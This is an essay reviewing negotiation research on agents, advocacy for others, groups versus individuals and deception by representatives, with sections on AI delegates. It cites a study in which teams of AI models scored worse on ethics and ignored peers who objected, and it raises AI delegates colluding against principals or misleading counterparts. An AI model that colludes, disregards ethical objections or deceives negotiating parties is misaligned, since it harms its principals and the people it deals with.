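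People don't always respond well to an agent's rule, even when they know it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer and told them what strategy it followed. The computer cooperated until its opponent failed to, and then never cooperated again. Only 1–3% of the participants always chose the theoretically best response, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Croson and Mnookin's students had a much easier problem, with only one or two choices to make. They may also have been better at it than the average client.

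### When lawyers know each other

Court records give some evidence of how real lawyers behave. *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?* (Johnston and Waldfogel, 2002) studied about 2,000 civil cases filed in a federal court in Pennsylvania in 1994. Very few pairs of opposing clients met often, but their lawyers did. Cases ended sooner and were more likely to settle when the two lawyers faced each other repeatedly.

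Johnston and Waldfogel accounted for how quickly each lawyer usually worked, so the result doesn't just come from fast lawyers meeting other fast lawyers. The result is still weaker evidence for commitment than for cooperation. Two lawyers who expect to meet again can punish each other directly, even if their clients know nothing about their reputations. They may also understand each other better, or meet most often in cases that settle easily.

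Familiarity can also make lawyers fight harder. *When Friends Become Foes* (Uribe, Sytch and Kim, 2019) examined 4,913 American lawsuits over patents, trademarks and copyrights. If the clients had never sued each other before, the estimated chance of a trial was 19% when none of the opposing lawyers had worked on the same side of an earlier case, and about 5% when all of them had. If the clients had a history of suing each other, past collaboration between the lawyers raised the chance of a trial to about 27%.

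These figures are for the extremes, since only 34 cases involved opposing lawyers who had all worked together. When a fifth of the opposing lawyers had worked together, the estimated chance of a trial was 14% if the clients had never sued each other and 18% if they had.

Uribe and colleagues think lawyers fight former collaborators to prove their loyalty to a suspicious client. For example, a lawyer might refuse to move a hearing by a day when the opposing lawyer's child is sick. To measure this, Uribe and colleagues counted how often the two sides recorded agreements in the court file. Former collaborators who represented hostile clients made fewer agreements, but this explained only 16% of the effect on trials and 4% of the effect on case length. Lawyers may have shown their loyalty in other ways, or something else may account for much of the effect.

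Collusion is an unlikely explanation. Lawyers who wanted to run up fees could prolong a case and then settle it, which would be safer for them than a trial. The clients don't seem to have gained from the extra fighting. When old enemies had lawyers who had worked together, share prices reacted worse to the end of the case, and the average loss in market value was more than $120 million. Uribe and colleagues found no sign that clients chose lawyers because of their past work with the other side, but they acknowledge they can't rule out other hidden differences between the cases.

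For Gilson and Mnookin's argument, this means that a lawyer has to protect both a reputation for cooperation, which other lawyers may value, and a reputation for loyalty, which clients value. The two are compatible if the client hired the lawyer in order to cooperate. But a client who sees every courtesy to the other side as a betrayal gives the lawyer a reason to fight rather than cooperate.

### What the agent must be like

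The argument doesn't require the agent to be a lawyer, or even a person. If both clients would do better by cooperating, an agent can commit one of them to it when the following conditions hold:

1. Before the case begins, the opponent can tell that the agent cooperates, and can be sure that this agent will handle the case.
2. The agent keeps cooperating when its principal would gain from a betrayal. In the $100 example, it must withstand a bribe or threat worth up to $20.
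3. Once the case has begun, the principal can't override the agent, replace it or work around it for less than the $20 a betrayal would bring.
4. The agent can recognise whether the opposing agent is cooperative, and it tells its principal the truth about this while switching is still cheap.
5. The agent doesn't collude with the opposing agent against the principals.

A human lawyer's reputation helps with most of these conditions, because opponents know what to expect and the lawyer has something to lose. The lawyer's own cooperation is therefore a stake effect. But the benefit to clients is a rule effect, because Croson and Mnookin's fixed rules, which had no stake, still changed what the students chose. Clients should get the same benefit from any agent that meets the conditions, whatever makes the agent cooperate.

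An AI delegate has no career at risk, so its provider would have to meet the conditions in some other way. A delegate that nobody can bribe would meet the second condition but could still fail the third. If its owner can secretly change its instructions during the negotiation, the other side has no more reason to trust the delegate than to trust the owner.

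## Asking for more on behalf of others than for oneself

Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyers can make promises that nobody would believe from their clients. A representative may also find asking for money easier than the principal does. Someone who would accept an employer's first salary offer might argue hard for a colleague's raise.

Researchers call bargaining for one's own benefit *self-advocacy* and bargaining for someone else's benefit *other-advocacy*. Other-advocacy does not require accountability, because the other person need not watch the talks, judge the result or even hear about it. In practice, other-advocacy and accountability are hard to separate, because someone who bargains for a friend may feel accountable even if the friend will never ask about it.

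### Candidates and mentors

Most of the research concerns women and pay. *Constraints and Triggers* (Bowles, Babcock and McGinn, 2005) found that negotiating for someone else instead of oneself made more difference for women than for men. *When Does Gender Matter in Negotiation?* (Pradel, Bowles and McGinn, 2005) describes an experiment in which executives negotiated the pay for a new management job. Half played the candidate and half played the candidate's mentor, and nobody had information about what the job should pay.

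Women playing mentors, who bargained for somebody else, got 18% more than women playing candidates, who bargained for themselves. Men got about the same in both roles, and about as much as the female candidates.

In another experiment, Bowles and colleagues found that the effect shrank when negotiators had a clearer idea of the bargaining range. They saw a similar pattern in the job market, where everyone was negotiating for themselves. Bowles and McGinn report in *Untapped Potential in the Study of Negotiation and Gender Inequality in Organizations* that among 525 graduating MBA students, women accepted salaries 5% lower than comparable men. The gap was 10% in industries where students had little information about normal salaries, and there was no significant gap in other industries.

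### Expected backlash

Amanatullah and Morris (2010), in *Negotiating gender roles*, proposed that women hold back when bargaining for themselves because they expect *backlash*, meaning that other people will dislike or punish them for seeming pushy. Women have less reason to hold back when bargaining for somebody else, because the same firmness then looks caring.

In their main experiment, participants negotiated a starting salary with a computer program. Photographs and voice messages led them to think it was a person. Some bargained for themselves and others for a friend. According to Columbia Business School's *Role of Gender in Workplace Negotiations* (2011), women bargaining for themselves gave up nearly 20% of the total value of the salary in the first round. They conceded more than men did, and more than women bargaining for someone else. Whether men bargained for themselves or for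 a friend made no difference to how much they conceded. Women hoped for salaries as high as men did, so low ambitions don't explain the result.

In both experiments, women did better for others than for themselves. Among the executives, women stood out by doing well when they were helping somebody else. Only the second experiment found that women fell short compared with others when they asked for themselves, which is what fear of backlash should produce.

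Mazei, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*, repeated the Amanatullah and Morris experiment closely with 517 participants. Women again asked for less than men and expected a bad reaction at lower salaries. But it made no significant difference whether they were negotiating for themselves or for a friend. The online supplement, *Gender Differences in Negotiation*, lists these averages for participants who passed the attention checks:

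| | Women, own salary | Men, own salary | Women, friend's salary | Men, friend's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary they hoped for | $59,594 | $62,451 | $59,330 | $59,246 |
| Salary at which they expected a bad reaction | $55,832 | $58,343 | $54,806 | $55,885 |
| First request | $54,536 | $58,062 | $53,378 | $56,571 |

In the first requests, the gap between men and women was about $3,500 when they asked for their own salary and $3,200 when they asked for a friend's. The difference between those gaps, about $300, has a margin of error of roughly $2,900. A sizeable effect of the kind Amanatullah and Morris reported is therefore still possible, but bargaining for a friend probably doesn't close the gap completely. Both sexes asked for slightly less for a friend than for themselves.

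A few results do give some support to the original theory. Women rated themselves as less competitive than men did, and this difference was smaller among people bargaining for a friend. On a questionnaire about fear of backlash, women scored higher than men only among people who had negotiated for themselves. However, participants filled in that questionnaire after the experimenters had told them about the 2010 findings. The salaries people hoped for fit the theory less well. Men aimed about $3,200 higher for themselves than for a friend, while women aimed for about the same in both cases.

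The experiment also has limits as a model of real bargaining. The program never offered more than $39,000, so 82% of the negotiations ended in impasse, and everyone received the same fee regardless of the outcome. About half of the participants reported suspicions, but excluding them didn't make the missing effect appear.

Before the replication, the wider literature seemed to support an effect of other-advocacy. In 2015 Mazei and other colleagues published *A Meta-Analysis on Gender Differences in Negotiation Outcomes and Their Moderators*, which covered more than 10,000 negotiators. Men got better economic results than women on average, but the gap was smaller when people negotiated for someone else. A comparison of this kind is between different experiments, which may also differ in other ways.

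More recent work suggests there is often no gender gap to close. Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026), in *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical*, found no gender difference in economic results across studies with more than 2,000 participants. Advocating for others may therefore help women in some settings, particularly where nobody knows the going rate, but it seems best not to treat this as a general fact about women. Mazei and colleagues didn't repeat the executives' experiment, so the 18% could still be right for negotiations like that one.

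### Backlash, duty or distance

Even if the effect is limited to some settings, its cause matters because an AI delegate might share some of the possible causes but not others. There are three plausible explanations.

Fear of backlash can explain why women ask for more for others than for themselves only if counterparts punish women for asking firmly on their own behalf and are more forgiving when women ask for others. Women must also know this and lower their own requests because of it. There is some evidence that counterparts do punish women who ask firmly for themselves. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Having More Power at the Bargaining Table Helps Women* describes a study, led by Dannals and Zlatev, of more than 2,500 people. Men did better than women only when they negotiated from a strong position, and the researchers attribute this to counterparts penalising women with good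 alternatives for being too assertive.

The claim that women expect more forgiveness when they ask for others is weakly supported. In the replication, women expected a bad reaction starting at $55,832 when asking for themselves and at $54,806 when asking for a friend, so if anything they felt slightly less free to ask on a friend's behalf. The link between expecting a bad reaction and asking for less has better support, since this expectation statistically accounted for about half of the gender gap among people negotiating for themselves. But fear may not be the cause, because someone who thinks $55,000 is a reasonable salary may both ask for that amount and expect a bad reaction to anything higher.

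The second explanation is duty. People may feel more obliged to get a good deal for somebody who depends on them than for themselves, and work harder as a result. Pradel and colleagues explain the executives' results this way, suggesting that responsibility for another person particularly energised the women. Duty can explain why men did no better as mentors only if they felt this responsibility less or were less affected by it.

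The third explanation is emotional distance. Asking for a raise invites an employer to say what you are worth, and a refusal can hurt. A refusal hurts less when the raise is for somebody else, so it is easier to risk. Lawyers may judge settlement offers more calmly than their clients do for a similar reason. Salary experiments are a poor test of this explanation, because participants with no real job at stake may already be detached.

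The explanations predict different things about how much more people will ask for others than for themselves:

| | The negotiator is anonymous | The principal is a stranger | The negotiator is a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of backlash | No difference between the roles | The difference remains if helping a stranger also looks kind | Little or no difference |
| Duty | The difference remains | It shrinks if duty comes from affection, but not if it comes from having taken on the job | A difference, unless men feel less responsible |
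| Emotional distance | Most of the difference remains | It grows | A difference for any man who finds it hard to ask for himself |

The best evidence on anonymity comes from people bargaining for themselves. In *Communication architecture affects gender differences in negotiation* (Greenberg and Petrie, 2025), buyers and sellers agreed on a price by video, voice or text. Women earned 6.2% less than men when a face or voice revealed their gender, and the same as men when the text was anonymous or software altered the voices. The gap closed because men's earnings fell. Women's earnings did not rise, although the backlash explanation predicts that women will ask for more when nobody knows who they are. Women were also more likely to tell the truth about what the good was worth to them, and men told bigger lies, which helped men when gender was visible. This difference in honesty would produce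 a gap even if no woman feared backlash.

There is less evidence about strangers. The executives' candidate was only a role in an exercise, so if duty explains the 18%, that duty probably came from taking on the job, not from affection. In the replication, 71 of the people negotiating for a friend didn't picture the friend as having a particular gender. Among them, women expected less backlash than men, the reverse of the usual pattern, but their requests didn't show a similar change. A reviewer of the paper suggested that people who couldn't imagine a specific friend may not have found the situation realistic.

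The results for men count against simple versions of duty and distance. Men did no better for others than for themselves in either of the original experiments, and by the last round of the replication they were asking for significantly less for a friend than for themselves. Fear of backlash could even lead men to ask for less for others. In *Be an Advocate for Others, Unless You Are a Man*, evaluators thought male job candidates who advocated for others were less competent than women who did the same, and penalised them for it, although these candidates were not negotiating.

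Backlash probably affects some men too. *Lower-class employees face greater professional backlash for negotiating their salaries* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people from lower-class backgrounds negotiate less often and face harsher penalties when they do. If fear of backlash explains why women ask for more on behalf of others than for themselves, men from lower-class backgrounds should do the same.

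### A friend's salary, by email

Suppose Beth has a job offer and her friend Anna agrees to negotiate the salary by email, writing as Beth. The employer thinks Beth is asking for herself, so any backlash will fall on Beth. Anna's own reputation and money are not at stake.

If Anna is bargaining for Beth and asks for more than Beth would have, we can't tell why. She may feel a duty to Beth, be less afraid of a refusal, or be careless about a backlash that Beth will suffer instead of her. If Anna asks for as little as Beth would have, she may be protecting Beth from that backlash. Duty would then make her more cautious instead of bolder, and both duty and fear of backlash would explain her request.

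We learn more if Beth writes the emails herself but signs them as Anna, "on behalf of my friend Beth". Beth still gets the money and still faces any refusal, but the employer now sees one woman helping another. If Beth asks for more than she would under her own name, the reason is how the request looks to the employer. If she asks for the same amount, duty or distance better explains any extra Anna would ask for on Beth's behalf.

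### When the employer knows whose delegate it is

An AI delegate is in Anna's position. It has no salary or feelings to protect, so if the effect comes from the negotiator's own stakes, it should have no reason to ask for less for one person than for another. It might still do so by imitation, or because of assumptions about its principal. Bowles (2012), in *Psychological Perspectives on Gender in Negotiation*, describes the 1986 surveillance experiment by Pruitt, Carnevale and colleagues as a test of the constituent's gender. Representatives of either gender bargained more contentiously when a male constituent was watching and more cooperatively when a female one was. A model given its user's name could guess the user's gender and adjust its bargaining in the same way, which is one way users' traits might affect their delegates' results.

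The counterpart may also treat owners differently even if their delegates behave identically. Bowles describes a study of 306 negotiations at new-car dealerships in which trained buyers followed the same script. Dealers still offered lower prices to men than to women, and to white buyers than to Black buyers. A delegate that uses the same words for everyone could get similarly unequal results if dealers know whom it represents.

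In a salary negotiation, a delegate's bold request may also cost the owner money. Suppose an employer has offered $70,000 and the owner's next best job is worth $60,000 to them. The delegate asks for $75,000. If the employer takes offence, it withdraws the offer. Otherwise, it is equally likely to agree or to stay at $70,000. Asking benefits the owner on average only if the chance of offence is below 20%. With a 10% chance, the owner gains $1,250 on average, and with a 25% chance they lose $625. If employers are quicker to take offence at women or at people from lower-class backgrounds, the same request could help one owner and harm another.

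Whether an employer would blame a candidate for an AI delegate's request probably depends on what the employer can learn about the candidate from it. If every delegate asks for 7% more by default, the employer learns little from a high request. If the candidate had to choose an aggressive setting, the employer may react as though the candidate had written the message. An experimenter could test this by showing managers the same request for $75,000, attributed to the candidate, a friend or an AI delegate, and asking whether they still want to hire the candidate.

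A delegate that tries to protect its owner from backlash would ask for less for the people whom employers already treat worst, and so help to keep their pay low. But if it ignored the risk, it would expose those owners to backlash without their agreement. It could instead tell the owner how risky it thinks a request is and let the owner decide how much to ask for.

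## Why groups and their delegates compete more than individuals

Anna was bargaining for one friend, but a union or a company bargains for many people. Even in a game as simple as the prisoner's dilemma, two groups usually compete more than two individuals do. Psychologists call this the *interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect*, or the discontinuity effect. The psychologist John Thibaut chose the name because relations between groups are often hostile even when the people in them are friendly.

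Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues ran many of the experiments. In a recent one, *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (2025), Wildschut and Insko told each of 398 students at a British university either that they would deal with one other student or that their group of about ten would deal with another group. Each side had to choose X or Y. If both chose X, everyone got 60 credits, and if both chose Y, everyone got 40. If only one side chose Y, it got 80 and the other got 20. Choosing Y therefore earned a side 20 more credits whatever the other side did, but both sides did worse if both chose Y than if both chose X.

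The experimenters explained the payoffs with examples, gave a short quiz, and asked how honest and trustworthy the students expected the other side to be. The students then had a minute to choose. Those in groups also chose alone, but they believed that a majority vote would decide for their group and that each member would earn the credits shown. Even though none of the students talked to each other, 69% of those in groups chose Y, compared with 43% of those playing as individuals. Other students played versions in which one side had more power over the payoffs. Across all versions, 74% of group members and 63% of individuals competed.

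The gap between individuals and groups can be wider when group members actually decide together. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther had students play ten rounds against the same opponent before moving on to another. Individuals cooperated 78% of the time, and groups of three only 32%.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons from 48 experiments and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The difference was larger when group members made a joint decision and when the two sides' interests conflicted more sharply. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate both cooperation and competition. Surprisingly, it was larger when the two sides could talk freely. Talking probably helps individuals cooperate more than it helps groups, because groups trust promises to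 cooperate less and exploit them more.

### Distrust, greed and cover from blame

A group may compete because it expects the other side to, or because it wants to take advantage of a side that cooperates. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) compared sets of three people, each supposedly facing another set of three, to separate the effect of being a group from the effect of facing one. Sometimes both sets had to follow a majority vote, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did. People competed least when neither set voted and most when both did. When only one set voted, it made no significant difference which one.

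Facing a group therefore seems to matter about as much as belonging to one. Distrust of groups would explain this, but people might also feel less bad about taking money from a group than from a person.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation. In the standard version of Wildschut and Insko's game, group members expected no worse of the other side than individuals did, but they still competed more. Group members also rated earning more than the other side as a stronger reason for their choice, at 4.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 for individuals. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

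One possible reason for this greed is that members encourage each other. *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 1994) found that discussions between groups contained more expressions of fear and greed than discussions between individuals. Gong and colleagues suggest that members also use arithmetic to persuade each other that competing always pays more. If each person has an even chance of noticing this, a group of three has a 7 in 8 chance of including someone who does. In 13 of the 14 groups the researchers recorded playing the ordinary game, members accepted every suggestion to increase profits by no longer cooperating. But neither encouragement nor persuasion can explain why Wildschut and Insko's students competed more without any discussion.

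Groups may also protect their members from blame, since outsiders can't tell who voted for what. *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (Schopler, Insko and colleagues, 1995) tested this by telling some group members that the other group would learn how each of them had voted. These members competed less, as the explanation predicts.

Finally, a group gives people an excuse for greed, because they can tell themselves it is for the others' sake. Some may mean it. Wildschut and Insko describe research in which people prone to guilt competed less than others when playing for themselves, but more when playing for a group whose interests the experimenters had brought to mind. Paying representatives a fixed fee could separate selfishness from loyalty, because they would have no personal gain to excuse but could still compete out of loyalty to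 the group.

### One person deciding for a group

A representative who decides alone has nobody to encourage or persuade them, so any extra competitiveness must have another cause. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) reports an experiment with 236 female students. Each sat in a separate cubicle and played once against the person in the opposite cubicle. Some played only for themselves. Others believed they belonged to a group of three whose members would share their earnings equally. Each student thought for a minute, talked to her opponent by video for another minute, and then wrote down her choice.

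Some of the students expected to meet the other two people on their side afterwards and discuss what they had done. The rest expected to leave separately, with their choices kept secret. After choosing, all the students answered questions about what they thought the others on their side had wanted.

| | Chose to compete | Thought the others on their side wanted them to compete |
|---|---|---|
| Played for themselves, in secret | 17% | 22% |
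| Played for themselves, expected a meeting | 14% | 14% |
| Played for a group, in secret | 26% | 50% |
| Played for a group, expected a meeting | 50% | 55% |

Students who played for a group were much more likely to think that the others wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected to meet them afterward. But they competed significantly more than individuals only when they expected to meet them. Their belief about what the others wanted seems to have affected their play only when they had a stake in how the others would react. This also qualifies Blake and Mouton's claim that loyalty to the group makes representatives competitive, since loyalty seems to have had little effect when students didn't have to face the others.

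The evidence for this result is not very strong. The extra effect of the meeting on those playing for a group was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a second one. Students who had competed may also have decided only afterwards that the others wanted them to compete.

Still, it fits the experiment on protection from blame. People competed less when the other group would know what they had done, and more when their own group would know. The effect of being identifiable therefore depends on who will judge them.

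Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007) found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who had to answer to their group were also more competitive than individuals. In a second experiment, guilt-prone leaders who didn't have to answer to anyone competed less than accountable leaders, and not significantly more than individuals. A leader's conscience can apparently keep them from exploiting the other side when they don't have to answer to their group.

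But representatives sometimes behave differently from individuals even when they decide in private. *Trust and reciprocity behavior and behavioral forecasts* (Song, 2008) used a version of the trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. People who decided privately for a group of three trusted the other side less than when they decided for themselves. Their trust depended on how much they expected to get back. Perhaps people are more careful with money that isn't only theirs, much as a broker who is unsure of the owner's limit may hold out for a higher price.

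Gender may also explain some of the difference between these results. Song, Cadsby and Morris (2004), in *Other-Regarding Behavior and Behavioral Forecasts*, had people divide money between themselves and a passive recipient. Men kept more when they were responsible for a group, while women behaved similarly whether or not they were. The cubicle experiment included only women, so men playing for a group might have competed more even in secret.

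It is less clear whether a lone representative trusts as much as a whole group would, because studies of groups disagree. Song (2004, *Trust and Reciprocity*) found that groups deciding by consensus trusted as much as individuals but returned less. Kugler, Bornstein and colleagues (*Trust between individuals and groups*) found that groups that talked face to face trusted less than individuals but were just as trustworthy.

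### When groups cooperate more

How much more groups compete than individuals depends heavily on the payoffs. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, found that groups competed more as the conflict of interest grew, but individuals did not. They also argued that there is no reason to expect a difference in a purely distributive negotiation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, since individuals cannot cooperate there either. If so, a housing association's broker should haggle over the price no harder than a homeowner, but might be less willing to mention a useful moving date. The evidence on distributive negotiations is mixed, though, since Loschelder and Trötschel (2010) found the effect in one.

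Groups can cooperate more than individuals when losses are uncertain. In the game that Gong and colleagues used, cooperating meant paying 45 tokens for protection. If both sides paid, each lost only the 45 tokens. If neither paid, each lost 52, and if only one paid, the payer lost 65 and the other lost 40. In a second version, the average losses were the same, but a side could be certain of its loss only if both paid. If neither paid, each had a 52% chance of losing 100 tokens and otherwise lost nothing. In this version, groups cooperated 52% of the time and individuals 22%.

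Most of this reversal came from individuals, whose cooperation fell by 56 percentage points while groups' cooperation rose by 20. Gong and colleagues suggest that group members didn't want to be blamed for recommending a gamble that went wrong. Their recordings offer some evidence that groups were cautious. Of 30 groups, 11 turned down at least one suggestion to stop paying, and 59% of these refusals were about risk. But the experiment didn't test whether fear of blame was the reason.

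This matters for bargaining because accepting an offer is often safer than holding out for a better one. A union committee that would hide information to gain an advantage might also accept a modest offer to avoid the risk of a strike. So the discontinuity effect doesn't imply that groups will be tougher at every stage of a negotiation.

Repeating the game doesn't eliminate the effect, which also appeared in the ten-round games. Facing an opponent who reciprocates seems to reduce it more, perhaps because a group soon learns that it will lose by competing. Most of the participants were students playing short games for small sums, so the size of the effect in real negotiations is uncertain. Lingo and colleagues found no clear sign of it in the outcomes of their small logging experiment. Researchers have also found the effect outside American laboratories, in Japan and the Netherlands, and in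 diaries of everyday life.

### Delegates for organisations and teams of models

An AI delegate has no personal blame to escape by hiding in a group, but a counterpart may still distrust the organisation behind it. A buyer who would tell a homeowner about their plans might say nothing to a property company's delegate, however the delegate behaves. The company could have its delegate say from the start that it will match the buyer's openness step by step, and then do so. The gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals is smaller against opponents who reciprocate, which suggests that this could help.

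An AI delegate might also assume that an organisation wants it to compete. To test this, an experimenter could have the same model play for either one homeowner or a housing association with 40 members, and tell half the copies in each case that their principal will discuss the result with them. If only the copies that expect a discussion with the association compete harder, they are behaving like the students in the cubicles, even though they don't have to face anyone. That would suggest that they are imitating people, or guessing that members who ask about the result care more about winning.

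Companies also use teams of models, which may behave differently from a single model. No published experiment seems to have compared the two in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The closest is *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), in which models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas as individuals, under competition between groups, or with both combined. One model, Qwen3, cooperated little in the first two conditions and more when they were combined. But the models in each group played separately, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when several models make one decision together.

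Experiments on other tasks do find differences between teams and single models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to both. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, ethics meant how well a plan fitted the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Single models also refused more tasks, but about 78% of the ethics gap on the consulting tasks remained after excluding refusals.

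Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the way teams divide their work. A model that produces only a financial forecast may never evaluate whether the whole plan is acceptable. When some models did raise objections, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. This resembles how people in groups leave responsibility to each other, but it doesn't require fear of blame. In a house sale, a model that only drafts counteroffers might not account for the owner's wish to stay on good terms with the buyers. The gap nearly closed with Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and the GPT models showed no consistent gap, so the problem isn't inevitable.

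Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to judge moral dilemmas alone and after discussion in pairs or threes. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several others, all six found the harm more acceptable after discussion. Human groups shift the same way, but apparently because they pay more attention to consequences, whereas the models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people they knew. In bargaining, a team that cares less about rules might exploit the other side more readily, while a more impartial team might give too little weight to its own principal.

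## Whether people deceive more readily for a principal

Exploiting the other side in a negotiation often means deceiving them, and a representative can do this in several ways. Suppose a lawyer is negotiating the sale of a house whose cellar floods every spring. The lawyer could lie about a fact by telling the buyer that the cellar is dry. The lawyer could bluff about the reservation value by saying that the owner won't take less than $320,000, when the owner would take $300,000. The lawyer could also not mention the flooding.

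### What lawyers may say

Most American states model their rules on lawyers' honesty on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1. The version in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) forbids a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to anyone else. The lie about the cellar breaks this rule, but the bluff ordinarily doesn't, because under the official comment, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement don't usually count as material facts.

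Lawyers also have no general duty to tell the other side about relevant facts. But a misleading half-truth or omission can amount to a false statement. A lawyer must also disclose a material fact when necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless confidentiality rules forbid it.

The ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game* describes how the association's ethics committee applied the rule to negotiation. Lawyers may exaggerate the strengths of a case and hide the client's bottom line. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when it would cost $20, and an injured plaintiff's lawyer may not conceal that the client has died. The committee also warned that careless wording can turn a bluff into a false statement of fact. A lawyer can bluff that the owner won't go below $320,000, but saying that the owner turned down $315,000 yesterday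 is a lie if nobody made that offer. Falsely claiming that a board must approve the deal is probably a lie too.

It is harder to judge when a lawyer may stay silent. The State Bar of Arizona's magazine gives the example of a lawyer who learns that an injured client probably won't need expensive future care. The lawyer can't lie about the cost, but it is unclear whether they must correct an opponent who still expects the client to need the care. Some of the statements the rule permits are also false, as Todd points out in a column for the District of Columbia Bar, so a lawyer can obey the rule and still mislead a buyer about $20,000.

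### Loyalty against conscience

Professional norms can lead lawyers to see lying for a client as loyalty. Condlin (1992), in *Bargaining in the Dark*, argues that these norms oblige lawyers to pursue whatever the client wants within the law, even if it hurts others. Yet lawyers do better in the long run if they cooperate and preserve relationships. Condlin suggests that much of their deceptive and contentious bargaining is a way of coping with these conflicting demands.

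A representative's conscience, licence and reputation, however, discourage deception. Suppose that lying about the cellar raises the price of a house from $300,000 to $320,000, and the buyer has a 5% chance of proving the lie. A broker who earns 1.5% gains $300. If the broker would lose a licence worth $100,000, the lie costs them $5,000 on average. Even if the sale would fail without the lie, the broker gains only $4,800. The owner gains $18,800 from the higher price after a 6% commission and, if a court would award the buyer $60,000, loses $3,000 on average. A selfish broker would therefore refuse to tell a lie that a selfish owner would want, though a loyal broker might agree to tell it.

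Deception may also be less useful than lawyers think. In a study reported in *Shattering Negotiation Myths* (Schneider, 2002), lawyers rated other lawyers' negotiating styles and effectiveness. The results contradicted the belief that adversarial bargaining works better than problem-solving, though lawyers may give higher ratings to opponents they liked dealing with.

A fair number of lawyers seem willing to deceive for a client, at least when answering a survey. Hinshaw and Alberts (2011), in *Doing the Right Thing*, asked lawyers whether they would join a client's misrepresentation. According to ASU News' *Hinshaw paper explores negotiation ethics*, nearly a third were willing to take part in the fraud when the client asked and another 20% weren't sure, which leaves only about half who would have refused.

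The survey doesn't show that lawyers are less honest for clients than for themselves, since they weren't asked what they would do in their own disputes. Saying yes in a survey also doesn't put a lawyer's licence at risk, as acting on that answer could. Some lawyers may have misjudged what the rule forbids, since *Attorneys and Negotiation Ethics* (Hinshaw, Reilly and Schneider, 2013) concludes that the profession has a genuine norm of ethical negotiation. Hinshaw and Alberts blame the way lawyers think about negotiation, which ASU News' *Hinshaw writes article for 'Harvard Negotiation Law Review'* describes as the belief that if one side wins, the other must lose.

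### What constituents seem to allow

To find out whether representing somebody makes people less honest, researchers have to compare representatives with people who bargain for themselves. In *Constituency Norms Facilitate Unethical Negotiation Behavior Through Moral Disengagement*, Aaldering, Zerres and Steinel (2020) did this with 173 people recruited online. The participants imagined that another team had come up with the same idea for an advertising campaign, and that they had to persuade that team to change its idea. They could lie because they knew things that the other team didn't, such as how long the work had taken. Half were to negotiate for their own team and half only for themselves.

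All participants then rated how willing they were to use nine unethical tactics, which included false promises and misrepresentation but not bluffs such as an inflated opening offer. Representatives averaged 3.54 on a seven-point scale and the others 3.03. A randomly chosen representative would be more willing than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62% of the time. The effect is modest, and the ratings measure only what people said they would do.

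The next experiment varied what the constituents wanted. Each of 171 students represented four people, who had supposedly left messages that either insisted on honesty or tolerated deception. Willingness to deceive rose steadily with the number of tolerant messages, from 2.50 with none to 4.50 with all four. Students told nothing about their constituents' attitudes averaged 3.67. A tolerant minority had no more influence than its share of the group, unlike a hawkish minority, which can make representatives disproportionately competitive.

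In a third experiment, 109 students negotiated against a computer program that they believed was another group's representative. They could send a ready-made message with each offer, and some of the messages were false promises or misrepresentations. Students with mostly tolerant constituents sent an average of 3.87 deceptive messages, compared with 2.79 for students whose constituents expressed no view and 1.76 for students with mostly strict constituents. Only the difference between the tolerant and strict groups was statistically significant.

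Aaldering and colleagues then tested whether constituents who only asked their representatives to be tough would have a similar effect. They used the advertising story again, with 167 students and later with 322 people online. Among the students, willingness to deceive averaged 4.27 with tolerant constituents, 4.03 with competitive ones and 3.31 with strict ones. The online averages were 3.79, 3.78 and 3.15. People whose constituents wanted a hard bargain were about as willing to deceive as people whose constituents had said lying was fine.

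These two experiments had no group with neutral constituents, so the competitive messages may have made people less honest, or the strict messages may have made them more honest. Either way, an owner who wants an honest broker should say so explicitly.

The proposed explanation is *moral disengagement*, meaning reasoning that excuses an act the person would normally think wrong. A representative might decide that rules should be flexible in a negotiation, or that the constituents are responsible. Representatives with tolerant or competitive constituents agreed more with such statements, and their agreement statistically accounted for roughly half of the difference in deception between representatives of competitive constituents and those of strict ones. But people who have already decided to lie may also agree that rules should be flexible, so the decision to lie could lead to the excuse.

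Two other results suggest that moral disengagement is only part of the explanation. In the first experiment, representatives were more willing to deceive than other people but did not score significantly higher on moral disengagement. Aaldering and colleagues also told some of the online participants that they were personally responsible and others that the constituents were, but this made no difference. Perhaps representatives simply do what they think their constituents would accept, which would be a belief effect and would not require an excuse.

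### Handing the lie to somebody else

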